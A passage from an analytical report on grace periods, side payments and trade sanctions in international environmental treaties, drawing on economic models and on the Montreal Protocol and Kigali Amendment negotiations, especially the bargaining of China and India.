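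Separate timetables are separate policies in this sense, so the model supports giving late starters their own dates instead of slowing everyone down or leaving them out. But it omits two ways a concession to one state can affect the others. Factories may move to the late starter, which raises the cost of cutting emissions elsewhere. Members with stricter terms may also resent the difference, as the United States did over Kyoto, according to Biniaz. Where either effect is strong, admitting a state on easy terms can still reduce what the others are willing to do.

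### Whether the prospect of better terms discourages early action

A concession can also change what states do before they receive it. *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (Hoel and Schneider, 1997) examines what happens when countries expect to be paid for cutting emissions without joining a treaty.

All the countries in the model have the same technology. Output rises with emissions, but each extra unit of emissions adds less output than the one before, and each unit emitted anywhere does harm b to every country. A country outside the treaty counts only the harm to itself, so it emits until one more unit is worth b to it. A coalition of n members counts the harm to all of them, so each member stops when one more unit is worth n times b. Countries outside also face a penalty unrelated to the environment, such as disapproval or exclusion from trade agreements,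 that grows with the number of members. Each country chooses once and cannot change its choice later. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

If the coalition pays each outsider exactly enough to cover its loss from cutting emissions, then for a coalition of a given size, emissions fall and nobody is worse off. But members know that the coalition would also pay for their cuts if they left, so leaving becomes more attractive. In the worked example with 100 countries, payments reduce the number that join from 54 to 3.

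Side payments can also greatly increase emissions. If the ideal cut is 60 per cent, the 100 countries emit about 82 units without side payments, 98 with them and 99 with no treaty. The result depends on the number of countries, since with eight or fewer, all of them join either way. Hoel and Schneider also caution against basing policy on one example, and they expect countries to cooperate more if they meet repeatedly, with or without side payments.

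A grace period differs from these payments because a state gets it only by joining. Like them, though, it can reward states that hold out. If governments expect later entrants to receive longer delays, they have a reason to wait. The 1987 Protocol avoided this by using fixed dates, so states that joined late got less time.

Countries can hold out by not investing. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes what economists call the hold-up problem. A country that has already built renewable energy can meet emission limits cheaply, so negotiators give it a tighter limit than countries that have invested less. Countries that expect this invest less before the talks. If investment falls far enough, they can all end up worse off than with no agreement.

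Later deadlines can also encourage countries to delay investment when governments negotiate them, because a state has a weaker claim to more time once its firms have switched to substitutes. The possible two-year deferral for Group 2 under the Kigali Amendment carries this risk, because it depends on how fast the relevant sectors grow. Harstad's models suggest addressing the problem with a long agreement whose limits are fixed well in advance, so that countries invest after the terms are settled. However, nobody really knows what the limits should be several decades from now.

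### The end-of-delay problem

When a grace period ends, the state has already received the delay it was offered for joining, and it may demand something more before it starts to comply.

This difficulty helps explain why a delay can make an agreement unstable. *Who will win the ozone game?* (1993), a Kiel Institute working paper by the economist Johannes Heister, reaches that conclusion about the Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay. Heister judges outcomes by subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each party's plan to be its best choice at every later stage as well as on the day it signs. A promise to comply in ten years meets this test only if the state will still want to keep it when the ten years are over.

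An example with the earlier numbers, which are not Heister's, shows how a delay can fail that test. Suppose membership gives the state trade worth 2 a year, which it would lose by leaving. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the trade is worth 40 on the day the state joins and the postponed shortfall is a loss worth 37, so the state gains by joining. Ten years later, complying means losing 3 a year to keep trade worth 2 a year, so the state would be better off leaving, even if it had joined in good faith. A government that foresaw this would have been keener to join, because ten years of trade followed by withdrawal is worth 15, while joining and complying is worth 3.

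The delay therefore affects whether the state joins, but not whether it later complies. Trade worth 1.84 a year was enough to persuade the state to join, but only penalties and rewards worth 3 a year will make it carry out its cuts.

The state can take advantage of its position without leaving, by asking for a further payment. Because the others gain 6 a year from its compliance, they would rather pay the missing 1 than lose that compliance. They might have to pay much more. Heister uses the Nash bargaining solution as a benchmark for what parties could have agreed if they had been able to bind themselves. When money can change hands freely, this solution splits the joint gain equally. In the example, leaving out any trade benefit, the joint gain from the state's immediate compliance is 60 (120 for the others less the state's shortfall of 60). An equal split would give the state 90 in all,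 with 60 to cover its shortfall and 30 as its share of the gain.

Heister argues that, judged by bargaining theory, developing countries did not exploit their relatively strong position in the talks over side payments. If he is right, they could still use that bargaining power when the delay ended. He also derives conditions under which payments and sanctions can produce stable cooperation. In the example, the state must stand to lose at least 3 a year if it fails to comply. A payment of 1 a year on top of the trade would be just enough, provided that the payment continues only while the state complies and the other members are willing to stop both the payment and the trade if it breaks its promise.

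### Trade sanctions

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and require substantial cuts, all at once. Governments can easily achieve one of these by giving up another. Russia joined the Kyoto Protocol with more emission rights than it needed. After the United States stayed out, Canada and Japan insisted on generous accounting for their forests and other carbon sinks as a condition of ratifying. A grace period similarly gives up some years of cuts to gain a member, and it adds no reason for that member to comply afterwards. Cutting off trade is the best-known way to supply the missing penalty.

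Barrett distinguishes trade restrictions that offset leakage from those that deter states from staying out of a treaty. An import tax set at the price home producers pay for their emissions, with a matching export rebate, can neutralise leakage but does not stop free-riding. A restriction meant to deter states from staying out can be much blunter because its purpose is to coerce, and members never have to use it if every state joins.

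His example of a threat that worked comes from the World Trade Organization. In 2002, the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the organisation's panels ruled against them. When the United States kept the tariffs, the European Union prepared its own on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

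The Union's threat was credible because the Union stood to gain from imposing the penalty. Barrett warns that potent trade restrictions in a climate treaty may lack both credibility and legitimacy. Members that impose them also lose trade, and they probably lose more after a long delay, because the late starter's market has had ten more years to grow. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions apply to non-parties, so a member that misses its deadline but stays in the treaty does not automatically trigger them.

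### Payment on results

The timing of a payment determines what the payer can still withhold. *Financial Transfers and Climate Cooperation* (Kerr, Lippert and Lou, 2019) compares payments made at different times. In each period of its model, countries first invest in clean technology and then choose high or low emissions. Some countries gain enough from cooperation to take part without being paid, and they can pay others that don't gain enough. If any country cheats, all of them return to business as usual permanently. A country therefore keeps its word as long as its future gains from cooperation outweigh the gain from one period of extra emissions.

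The richer members could pay in advance, after they see a country invest, or after they see its emissions. Payment after emissions requires the smallest transfers where it works, but some countries would not invest under that arrangement. These tend to be small countries with little clean technology, high investment costs and large cuts to make. Payment on investment can bring them in but requires larger transfers. The richer members get the advantages of both if they can deposit the money in advance with a trusted third party that releases it only when emissions are low.

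A grace period is most like payment in advance, because the state benefits from it before converting any factories and might then fail to comply. Governments can reduce this risk by dividing the obligation into steps. If a state must first report data, then freeze, then make small cuts, the others can see whether it intends to comply while they still have money or later concessions to withhold. Group 2's schedule gives them less warning because it leaves most of the cuts to the final year.

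### Conversion that a state will not undo

Once a state has paid to convert its factories, it may have no reason to stop complying. Suppose its yearly cost of 5 is made up of 4 for a one-time investment of 80, at 5 per cent interest, and 1 for running costs. Before it invests, complying costs more than the yearly benefit of 2. Once it has spent the 80, complying costs only 1 a year for the same benefit, so the state will keep to the limits without any threat or further payment.

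Harstad argues that a country with plenty of renewable energy gains little from burning more fossil fuel, so its promise to limit emissions is easier to believe. In his model, where countries can break their promises, the best agreement has them invest more in clean technology than they would if promises were binding.

A delay alone does not bring this about, because a state can reach its deadline without converting any factories. Helping the state convert during the delay is more effective. In the example, a contribution of a little over 60 towards the investment of 80 would make immediate compliance worthwhile, and the other members would not have to pay again. But conversion raises a hold-up problem, because a state that converts gives up its best argument for easier terms. If it expects another negotiation soon, it may put off converting until the new terms are fixed.

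Growing membership can also make states more likely to comply once a delay ends. Hoel and Schneider find that two coalitions can be stable under the same conditions, one with some of the countries and one with all of them, because the cost of staying outside rises with the number of members. An inducement that lasts only a few years could therefore move a treaty from partial to full membership, and states would stay after it ended because leaving had become too costly. The state that joined for trade worth 2 a year would comply ten years later if new members had raised the value of that trade above 3. However, the model takes the cost of being outside as given and omits the harm that trade sanctions do to the states that impose them.

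## Negotiating records, 1987 to 1992: did the ten-year delay bring developing countries in?

From September 1987 to June 1990, a developing country could get the ten-year delay by joining the Montreal Protocol, but there was no fund to pay its costs. This period comes closest to showing what the delay could achieve without money, although the treaty already provided for trade restrictions against non-members. The large developing countries should have joined then if extra time was enough, but held out for something more if delay only reduces the loss from joining, as the models suggest.

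### How negotiators settled on ten years and 0.3 kilograms

Developing countries took little part in the early talks, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) ran the negotiations. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) lists 33 governments at a session in Geneva in April 1987, 11 of them from developing countries. China and India were absent.

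Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, proposed a freeze that would bind industrial countries and any major producer or user in the developing world. The Argentine delegate wanted equity to come first, because industrial countries used several times as much per person and had caused more than 80 per cent of the pollution. The Egyptian delegate asked that exemptions be allowed, but added that the real incentive would be affordable substitutes and help in adopting them. So three years before the Fund existed, at least one developing country ranked money and technology above extra time.

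Meanwhile, industrial countries were preparing to penalize countries that did not join. The United States wanted a treaty that made it unprofitable to stay out, and the European Community proposed banning CFC imports from countries that had not signed.

In mid-July, the main terms of the delay were still undecided. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987) offered a delay of either five or ten years to any country whose use in 1986 was below a ceiling of either 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms per person, so a rich country with low use could have qualified. The lawyers who prepared the draft noted that the substantive work on this article was unfinished and asked the Montreal conference to take it up early. Two months later, the conference chose ten years, limited the delay to developing countries and set the ceiling at 0.3 kilograms, above both of the draft's options. Both numbers had moved in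 the developing countries' favour, though the draft does not name the governments behind each option.

The OECD reports that negotiators thought the ten-year delay would soften the cost of switching to more expensive substitutes and do little extra harm, since a country qualified only if its use of the controlled substances was low. But these countries' use was expected to grow. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, cites a projection that growth in Brazil, China, India and Indonesia alone would have doubled the 1986 level of CFC production, even if all four had kept to the rules.

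### Who joined before there was a fund

Mexico was the only developing country manufacturing the controlled chemicals that signed at the start. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation in 1987, recorded in *Ozone Diplomacy* how few others followed. Citing him, DeSombre writes that Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC-using developing countries to have joined by the 1989 talks in London. Benedick had helped negotiate the original offer, so he had little reason to understate its success.

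DeSombre notes that Mexico and Venezuela also showed an early interest in following the industrial countries' phase-out schedule. Two of the three early members were therefore not counting on the full ten-year delay, though they may have valued it in case substitutes came late.

Some governments may have waited because the terms were unclear. UNEP recorded that negotiators met in Nairobi in March 1988 and in The Hague that October to discuss, among other things, what "developing countries" and "basic domestic needs" meant. The protocol's members settled both questions at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, reports that their list of developing countries included every member of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, plus Albania, China, Mongolia and Namibia. China therefore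 knew two years before it joined that it counted as a developing country.

The same meeting made the delay less valuable to exporters. Members agreed that "basic domestic needs" did not cover expanding production of goods containing CFCs to supply other countries.

By 1989, according to Pfluger, China had twelve CFC factories to protect and India had four. At a conference in London that March, the Chinese delegation attacked the Protocol as unfair. China's environment commissioner proposed a global fund paid for entirely by industrial countries, and wanted them to supply substitutes for free. A Chinese official acknowledged that ozone loss would hurt China most, since one person in five was Chinese, but said the call for modernisation was so irresistible that China would keep producing the chemicals.

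The delay also left developing countries exposed to some of the treaty's economic effects. It postponed legal limits, but Gallagher writes that by June 1990 the controlled chemicals were becoming scarcer and more expensive, substitutes were generally unavailable, and the promised aid had not arrived.

### The London meeting and the Multilateral Fund

In 1987, industrial countries promised financial help without saying how much or through whom. At Helsinki in May 1989, more than 80 governments agreed in principle to phase out CFCs by 2000 and to create funding mechanisms. Setting up a fund took another 13 months. Gallagher, who attended the London meeting of June 1990 as legal adviser to Australia's youth delegation, describes what governments argued about.

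Negotiators disagreed over whether contributions to the fund should be compulsory and whether they should be additional to existing aid. The United States at first opposed any fund, apparently because it feared setting a precedent for more expensive environmental problems. In May 1990 it was still arguing that the money should come from existing World Bank resources. Donors wanted the World Bank to have a large role in running the fund, while a number of developing countries wanted UNEP to run it alone. India also argued that countries should be able to receive aid before they joined, which would have removed much of the reason to join.

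Nobody knew how much money developing countries would need. One study for UNEP estimated $240–300 million for all of them over the first three years. Tolba gave a range of $2 billion to $10 billion or more over 10 to 18 years. Consultants estimated that India alone would need $1 billion between 1990 and 2010, or about $50 million a year.

The London meeting set the Fund's budget for 1991–93 at $160 million, rising to $240 million if countries such as China and India joined. Even the larger sum was only $80 million a year for the whole developing world. Gallagher thought it too small and suggested that more money might have allowed governments to shorten the ten-year delay. If so, the delay was partly a substitute for money that donors would not provide.

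The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying rather than carrying on as before. Industrial countries contribute according to the scale that sets their UN dues, and each may give up to a fifth of its share as direct aid to particular countries. A committee of seven developing and seven industrial countries approves projects. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so donors cannot control the money alone.

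Technology was the last obstacle. India wanted the means to make CFC substitutes itself and threatened to hold up the agreement. On 28 June, the day before governments adopted the amendment, Tolba circulated a compromise, UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990), with the disputed wording in square brackets. One option made the "fulfilment" of developing countries' obligations "subject to" finance and technology, so they would have had no duty to comply without aid. Governments adopted the weaker option, under which only the capacity to comply would "depend upon" aid. Gallagher reports that India still took the new clauses to mean it could keep making CFCs if the technology did not arrive.

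The ten-year delay and the 0.3-kilogram limit appear in the same compromise text without brackets, which mark disputed wording. By then, governments agreed on the delay and were bargaining over money and technology.

### The Fund's first years

The Fund began slowly. At its third meeting, the committee rejected all the work programmes from the agencies carrying out its projects because it found them confusing and overlapping. By mid-1997, the UN Development Programme had paid out $62 million of the $158 million in its portfolio, according to the OECD. Donors nevertheless raised the budget to $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. By early 1999, DeSombre reports, they had paid in more than $847 million and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects. The committee expected these projects to end the use of 119,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by their power to destroy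 ozone, and about a third of that reduction had already happened. By November 2023, contributions had reached $5 billion, according to Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

Together, the Fund and the delay created a problem that neither would have caused alone. During the delay, a country could legally build more factories and expect the Fund to pay for converting them later. In 1996, China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The committee had already refused to pay for plants built after August 1995. Before paying to close or convert a factory, it later required proof that the country's overall use of the chemical would fall.

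### The three explanations against the dates

| Inducement | When it was available | Accessions that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay | From September 1987 | Few major users before 1990 |
| Trade restrictions | In the treaty from 1987; import ban from January 1990, export ban from January 1993 | South Korea in 1992 |
| Money | Agreed in principle in May 1989; Fund agreed in June 1990 | China in June 1991, India in 1992 |

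The delay cannot explain why China and India joined when they did, because its length did not change. They turned down the 1987 terms, which gave developing countries ten more years to make a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. After London, they accepted the same delay for a more demanding obligation, a complete phase-out, along with a fund.

The treaty had also included trade restrictions since 1987, but they had not brought China and India in. DeSombre explains that a country that imported its CFCs had to join to be sure of its supply, whereas both of these countries made their own and could have sold to others outside the treaty. If enough such producers had stayed outside, they could have formed a rival trading bloc.

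The restrictions worked better on countries that depended on foreign markets. South Korea made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it consumed in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and early estimates put its costs of adapting well above what it could expect from the Fund. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty allowed members to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs in non-member countries. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later, the members decided not to impose that ban because detecting traces of CFCs in finished goods would cost too much. The threat of a ban had apparently worked, though the OECD lists several other reasons for South Korea to join, including the Fund and the delay.

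Some smaller countries joined even though they did not qualify for the delay at the time. In 1991, the members ruled that Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were over the 0.3-kilogram limit and temporarily placed them outside Article 5. These countries stayed in the treaty without an immediate right to delay, though their governments may have expected to qualify when they joined, or to qualify later by cutting back.

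The evidence that money brought in China and India is better than the evidence that the delay did. Both made it clear before the London meeting that they would join only if they received adequate financial help. The London budget set aside extra money for countries like them, and China's accession on 14 June 1991 added $40 million to the Fund. India followed in 1992. The OECD suggests that once the Fund had brought in these two largest holdouts, the market outside the treaty was so small that the trade restrictions made joining worthwhile for practically everyone else. By 1997, the Protocol had 163 members.

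Brazil fits this pattern less well. It promulgated the Protocol by a decree of 6 June 1990, about three weeks before the London meeting, so DeSombre's date of 1992 for its accession better fits the London Amendment. By June 1990, governments had agreed to a fund in principle and the import ban was in force. Brazil may have been responding to either of these, or to the delay.

### Necessary but not enough

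DeSombre writes that the delay was "insufficient to convince most developing countries to join" while the financial help remained unspecified, but also that the treaty would not have been politically possible without different dates for different countries. These judgments can both be true if the delay was necessary but not enough. That fits the models, in which a delay reduces the other inducements needed but cannot replace them.

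The membership list before 1990 supports her first claim. Her second claim, about a treaty with a fund but no delay, has less support because nobody tried to negotiate one, so there is no record of how governments would have responded. There are still good reasons to think she is right. Such a treaty would have needed much more money at once, from donors who had resisted even $160 million, and developing countries would have had to replace their chemicals before substitutes were widely available.

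Pfluger explains the decisions of China and India by the advantages and disadvantages each country saw in joining. China's refrigerator makers exported and wanted to keep their foreign customers. Its environmental agency hoped to gain staff and influence by managing the Fund's projects, and its scientists favoured joining. In India, about two-thirds of the users were small or informal businesses that the government would struggle to find, let alone regulate. The environment ministry considered the phase-out costly and unpopular, and few domestic groups wanted it. Pfluger concludes that money and technology, backed by the threat of trade restrictions, outweighed these objections in India and made joining attractive in China, where the decision was easier.

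The comparison helps explain why India took longer. It does less to show which inducement mattered, because both countries received the same offer and both eventually joined. The evidence would be more convincing if one country had received only the money or only the delay. A cost-benefit account can also fit almost any outcome, since the analyst can always conclude afterwards that the benefits must have been larger.

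Several other things changed between 1987 and 1992. In 1988, an international scientific panel firmly linked CFCs to ozone loss, and manufacturers announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses. The London Amendment gave developing countries a collective veto over later changes to the timetable, replacing a rule that had weighted votes by consumption. Governments also needed time to ratify. The Protocol entered into force only in January 1989, and India took about two years to join even after the amendment was adopted, so some of the countries that had not joined in 1989 may just have been slow to ratify.

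Negotiating records are good evidence of what governments demanded, in what order, and what they finally accepted, but weaker evidence of the least they would have accepted. A country that intends to join anyway can gain by insisting on payment, and China and India had good reason to do so once donors had shown that they wanted both countries to join. Their demands in 1989 and 1990 therefore show that they wanted money as well as time, but not that they would have stayed out permanently without the money.

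### Whether the extra time was a favour

Many developing countries thought industrial countries owed them the delay, and did not see it as an inducement to join. With less than a quarter of the world's people, industrial countries used 88 per cent of all CFCs, according to figures from Benedick that Pfluger cites. Most of the chlorine that CFCs and halons had put in the atmosphere by 1987 therefore came from rich countries, and it would stay there for decades because the common ones last 75 to 110 years. Industrial countries had already used up much of what the ozone layer could tolerate.

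Equal percentage cuts would have preserved that inequality. Developing countries used about a tenth as much per person, and would still have done so if both groups had halved their use. Industrial countries had also grown rich with the help of cheap, safe CFCs. They were now asking others to develop without them and pay more for substitutes, often owned by companies in those same industrial countries. Indian critics called this green imperialism, and the activist Vandana Shiva objected that it shifted blame from manufacturers such as DuPont to millions of poor users. The complaint had some basis, since DeSombre notes that much of the Fund's money is spent on equipment, chemicals and expertise from firms in industrial countries.

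This argument establishes that rich countries should bear most of the cost. It is less clear that they should do so by letting poor countries emit for longer, because the extra ozone loss also harms people there. Rich countries could meet the same obligation without that harm by paying for poor countries to convert early. Responsibility for past damage also doesn't explain why the delay should be ten years instead of five.

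If the ten-year delay was an inducement, it failed unless it brought countries in, but if developing countries were entitled to it, it could be justified even if it changed no government's decision. A government that believes it is entitled to the extra time will also not see it as a concession in return for joining, and will ask for something more, as China and India did.

The two views also imply different recipients. An inducement should go to countries that matter to the treaty and would otherwise stay out, while an entitlement should go to every country with the same claim. The Protocol gave the delay to all developing countries below the limit, however small, as an entitlement would require. The extra $80 million in the Fund's first budget was much closer to an inducement, because it depended on large countries such as China and India joining.

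The difference matters most when the delay ends. A government that accepted extra time as an inducement has received what it was promised and now has to do its part, while one that saw the time as partial compensation can argue that rich countries still owe the rest. In June 1999, weeks before the developing countries' CFC freeze began, Malaysia said it would have to postpone its planned phase-out until more funding was available.

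## Negotiating records of the Kigali Amendment: how India obtained later dates than China

China and India both held out for funding before joining the Montreal Protocol, and they usually bargained together afterwards. But they took different positions at Kigali in October 2016, where China accepted a freeze on HFCs in 2024 and India obtained one in 2028. Both were developing countries with large cooling industries and access to the same fund, so comparing them helps to show what the extra time was for and what India gave in return.

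### From refusal to negotiation, 2009–2015

Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed bringing HFCs under the Protocol in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own proposal the next year, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016). China, India and other large developing countries opposed the idea until 2013, arguing that an ozone treaty had no authority over greenhouse gases.

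*Growing Apart* (Yang 2023) describes how this common front broke up. In June 2013, after talks with the United States, China agreed to use the Protocol to phase down HFCs. Three months later, after similar talks, India promised only to consider it. At that year's annual meeting, India still argued that any action would be premature. China had previously supported about half of India's interventions, but it supported none at that meeting.

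Yang reports that some in India felt betrayed, but that minds there changed because Indian companies and officials suspected that China would get ahead of them in markets, technology and financial help. Policy changed only after Narendra Modi became prime minister in May 2014. The United States linked possible investment in India's power sector to an agreement on climate change, and its secretary of state, John Kerry, met Modi after talks that summer. In September 2014 India agreed to regulate HFCs under the Protocol.

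India entered the negotiations two years before governments agreed on a separate timetable for its group, so that timetable cannot explain why it joined them. India could already expect some delay, because developing countries had received later deadlines for almost every chemical restricted earlier. It may still have accepted binding dates because of the extra years.

### What India asked for and what it got

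In April 2015 India proposed a 15-year "grace period" for all developing countries, according to Cooling Post, a trade news site. Eighteen months later India had given up part of the delay and most of its financial demand.

| Issue | India's proposal, April 2015 | India's offer, early October 2016 | Kigali result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's baseline | 2028–30 | 2024–26 | 2024–26 |
| India's freeze | 2031 | Correspondingly earlier | 2028 |
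| India's final limit | 15% of baseline in 2050 | Not specified | 15% of baseline in 2047 |
| Rich countries' cuts | 85% by 2035 | 70% by 2027 | 70% by 2029, 85% by 2036 |
| Payment | Full cost of conversion | More finance and technology | Agreed incremental costs |

Yang calls the 2015 proposal an opening gambit, and the Indian Cabinet's instructions support that reading. According to *Cabinet approves the negotiating position adopted by the Government*, an official announcement reposted by Indian Employees, negotiators could choose among three sets of baseline years between 2024 and 2030. India settled at the early end of that range. But the announcement also praises the outcome, so it may make the result look more planned than it was.

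Other developing countries had their own proposals. *HFC phase down*, a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, lists what each bloc wanted for developing countries after the July 2016 talks in Vienna.

| Countries | Baseline sought | Freeze sought | Freeze obtained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2028–30 | 2031 | 2028 | 3 years earlier |
| Iran | 2024–27 | 2029 | 2028 | 1 year earlier |
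| Gulf states | 2024–26 | 2028 | 2028 | None |
| Pakistan | Within 2019–25 | 2025–26 | 2028 | 2–3 years later |
| China | Within 2019–25 | 2025–26 | 2024 | 1–2 years earlier |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and others | 2021–23 | 2025 | 2024 | 1 year earlier |
| African and Pacific states, much of Latin America | 2017–19 | 2021 | 2024 | 3 years later |

India made the largest concession on the freeze date but still got the latest date, because its opening proposal was so much later than everyone else's. The last row matters as much for the climate. African, Pacific and many Latin American governments wanted developing countries to freeze in 2021, but they ended up in the same group as China, with a freeze in 2024. In Gilligan's model, separate limits prevent a reluctant state from loosening everyone else's. Kigali had only two timetables for nearly 150 developing countries, so the large users'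 preferences still delayed the freeze for most of them.

### The link to rich countries' cuts

In October, India offered to move its baseline forward by four years and cut HFC use by 10 per cent by 2032 if rich countries cut theirs by 70 per cent by 2027. Those countries had been proposing to reach that level in 2030, a pace that, according to Down To Earth, was hardly different from what would have happened without a treaty.

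The condition was partly about fairness and partly about prices. Down To Earth's *Countries close to agreeing on a dual baseline for HFC phase down* reports that India wanted developing countries' baselines tied to the point when rich countries had cut their HFC use to 30 per cent of their own baseline. India argued that by then manufacturers would have improved the substitutes and would be making them in large volumes. Faster cuts in Europe and America would therefore make India's own cuts cheaper. Developing countries also wanted rich countries to leave HCFCs out of their baselines, which would have tightened rich countries' limits further.

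India argued separately that China should go first. China was the largest producer and consumer of HFCs. By one 2014 estimate, it used 117 grams per person a year, compared with 17 in India and about 470 in rich countries. By the start of the Kigali meetings, developing countries had narrowed their five proposed baselines to two: an earlier one for China and any others that wanted it, and a later one for India and the rest.

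According to Down To Earth, rich countries led by the United States then opposed having two baselines. On 12 October the Centre for Science and Environment's *28th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016), an appeal from a Delhi campaign group, accused rich countries of "quibbling" over the dates. The next day India announced that its manufacturers of the refrigerant HCFC-22 would have to destroy, at their own expense, the by-product HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas. On the last day, Kerry and India's environment minister, Anil Dave, settled the remaining terms.

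India had asked rich countries to bring their 70 per cent cut forward by three years, but they moved it by only one and kept an HCFC allowance in their baselines. India moved its own baseline by the full four years it had offered. Down To Earth treats the result as a success for Indian diplomacy, but judging by its own figures, India's condition seems to have won only a modest concession. Other governments were also pressing for faster cuts.

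### Patents and the cost of going early

The main new substitutes were hydrofluoroolefins, or HFOs, which have little warming effect. The American companies Honeywell and DuPont developed them and held patents on their use, so other firms needed a licence to make, sell or use them. Down To Earth writes that these patents were due to expire in India in 2026 or 2028, and that India chose its baseline years for this reason. Yang writes that the patents on HFO-1234yf, the substitute for car air conditioners, were due to expire between 2025 and 2029, and thinks Indian industry would not have accepted a freeze before then.

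In 2016 HFO-1234yf cost four to ten times as much as the gas it would replace, Arunabha Ghosh and Vaibhav Chaturvedi wrote in The Hindu soon after the deal. Both worked at the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW), a Delhi research institute whose studies the Indian government cited. If India waited until the patents on HFO-1234yf expired, its manufacturers could make the chemical without a licence and competition would lower the price.

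The argument supports some delay but not the whole timetable. A freeze does not require every firm to switch, and India's first cut comes in 2032, after all the patent dates that Yang and Down To Earth give. Home air conditioners could use propane, which the Indian manufacturer Godrej was already putting in its products. Chinese firms, facing the same HFO patents, formed partnerships with the companies that held them.

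India also claimed that more time would lower the total cost, while the Protocol's expert panel found the opposite. CEEW and an Austrian research institute estimated that India's economy would spend €12 billion by 2050 under the Indian proposal and €34 billion under the North American one. They did not discount future costs, so paying later does not by itself explain the difference. The panel instead estimated what the Multilateral Fund would spend on converting factories in all developing countries, and how much the climate would benefit.

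| Proposal for developing countries | Emissions avoided by 2050 (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Cost to the Fund (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| North American | 75.9 | 3.4–5.3 |
| Island states | 74.9 | 4.6–7.0 |
| European Union | 53.3 | 5.6–8.5 |
| Indian | 26.1 | 9.3–14.2 |

By the panel's figures, the Indian dates would have avoided about a third as much warming gas at nearly three times the cost to the Fund. Both estimates could be right, because they measure different things. If a country waits, its firms build more HFC factories, which the Fund must later pay to convert, but its consumers can keep buying cheap HFCs for longer. Delay could therefore be an expensive side payment, because it would raise the donors' bill even as it saved India money.

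The panel's figures covered factory conversion but left out costs such as training and project preparation. Saudi Arabia, supported by Argentina, Egypt and others, asked for a fuller estimate. The American delegation replied that nobody could give exact figures until governments had settled what the amendment would cover.

### Why China accepted earlier dates

Yang explains the split by what each country's industry sold and how each government made decisions. Yang observed the Protocol's meetings from 2017 to 2019 and interviewed delegates, technical experts, companies and campaigners, most of whom had taken part throughout the HFC talks. The study also compared the dates each government accepted with the dates its industries and research groups had recommended. Yang took a closer match to mean that a group had more influence.

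China was the world's largest exporter of air conditioners and refrigerators. Its home market had levelled off, first in cities and then in the countryside, so manufacturers sought buyers in rich countries, which were turning away from HFCs. By 2015 Chinese factories could make four to five million propane air conditioners a year. The Multilateral Fund had paid for much of the work of converting the factories.

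Three Chinese industries that together accounted for 71 per cent of the country's HFCs by volume wanted the freeze to begin in 2027–29, or at least after 2024, but the government overrode them and accepted 2024. According to Yang, it could do this because industry associations and scientists advise Chinese ministries but have little power to hold them to a position.

Indian manufacturers sold mainly at home. SRF, the largest Indian producer of HFCs, expected the domestic market to grow by 10 to 12 per cent a year and tripled its capacity in 2014. The environment ministry consulted companies, industry associations and research groups before and during the talks. Appliance makers wanted the longest possible delay, the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW) supported the government's 2031 date, and the Centre for Science and Environment wanted a faster schedule. The agreed freeze date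 of 2028 fell between these positions.

Yang's evidence is better for China than for India, because China's government adopted an earlier date than its industries wanted and so was not just following them. India's date could have fallen in the middle of the domestic range for other reasons, since the Gulf states had already proposed 2028 and the United States was pressing for something earlier. The interviews also took place after the deal, when participants knew the outcome and may have reinterpreted their part in it. Three of the five Chinese industry reports did not consider the schedules under negotiation, so it is hard to measure how far they differed from the government's position.

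A simpler explanation, compatible with Yang's, is the timing of each country's growth. Ghosh and Chaturvedi expected India's air-conditioning market to take off only after 2025, while most of China's growth would come between 2015 and 2030. Reference years in 2020–22 would have included much of China's growth but little of India's, so China gave up less by accepting them.

Yang notes that the later schedule could also keep Indian firms from entering the world market for substitutes early, an advantage that Chinese exporters wanted.

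### Whether the Gulf states and Pakistan had the same reasons

The Gulf states' case had little in common with India's. India and China were the only developing countries that made HFCs, according to Ghosh and Chaturvedi, so the Gulf states had no producers to protect. As rich oil exporters, they also could not easily claim that they were too poor to pay for substitutes. Their main argument was their hot climate. At Kigali the United Arab Emirates said that finding alternatives suited to its climate would take efforts its government could not manage alone, and Saudi Arabia and Bahrain supported its claim to financial help.

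India made a weaker version of the same argument, saying it needed time to test substitutes at Indian temperatures. All ten countries could therefore cite heat as a technical reason for later dates, though some of them wanted those dates for other reasons.

Governments made two concessions to the heat argument. In April 2016, six months before they created Group 2, they agreed in principle to exempt certain air conditioners in very hot countries. The Group 2 dates then postponed the limits on every other use of HFCs, including foam-blowing, where outdoor heat is no obvious obstacle to cutting them. By the end of 2025, no country had made full use of the exemption, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's review *Looking back on 2025*. This is weak evidence about the Gulf countries, which are in Group 2 and will not need the exemption before 2028, but it suggests that the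 hot countries in Group 1, which had to freeze their HFC use in 2024, have managed without it so far.

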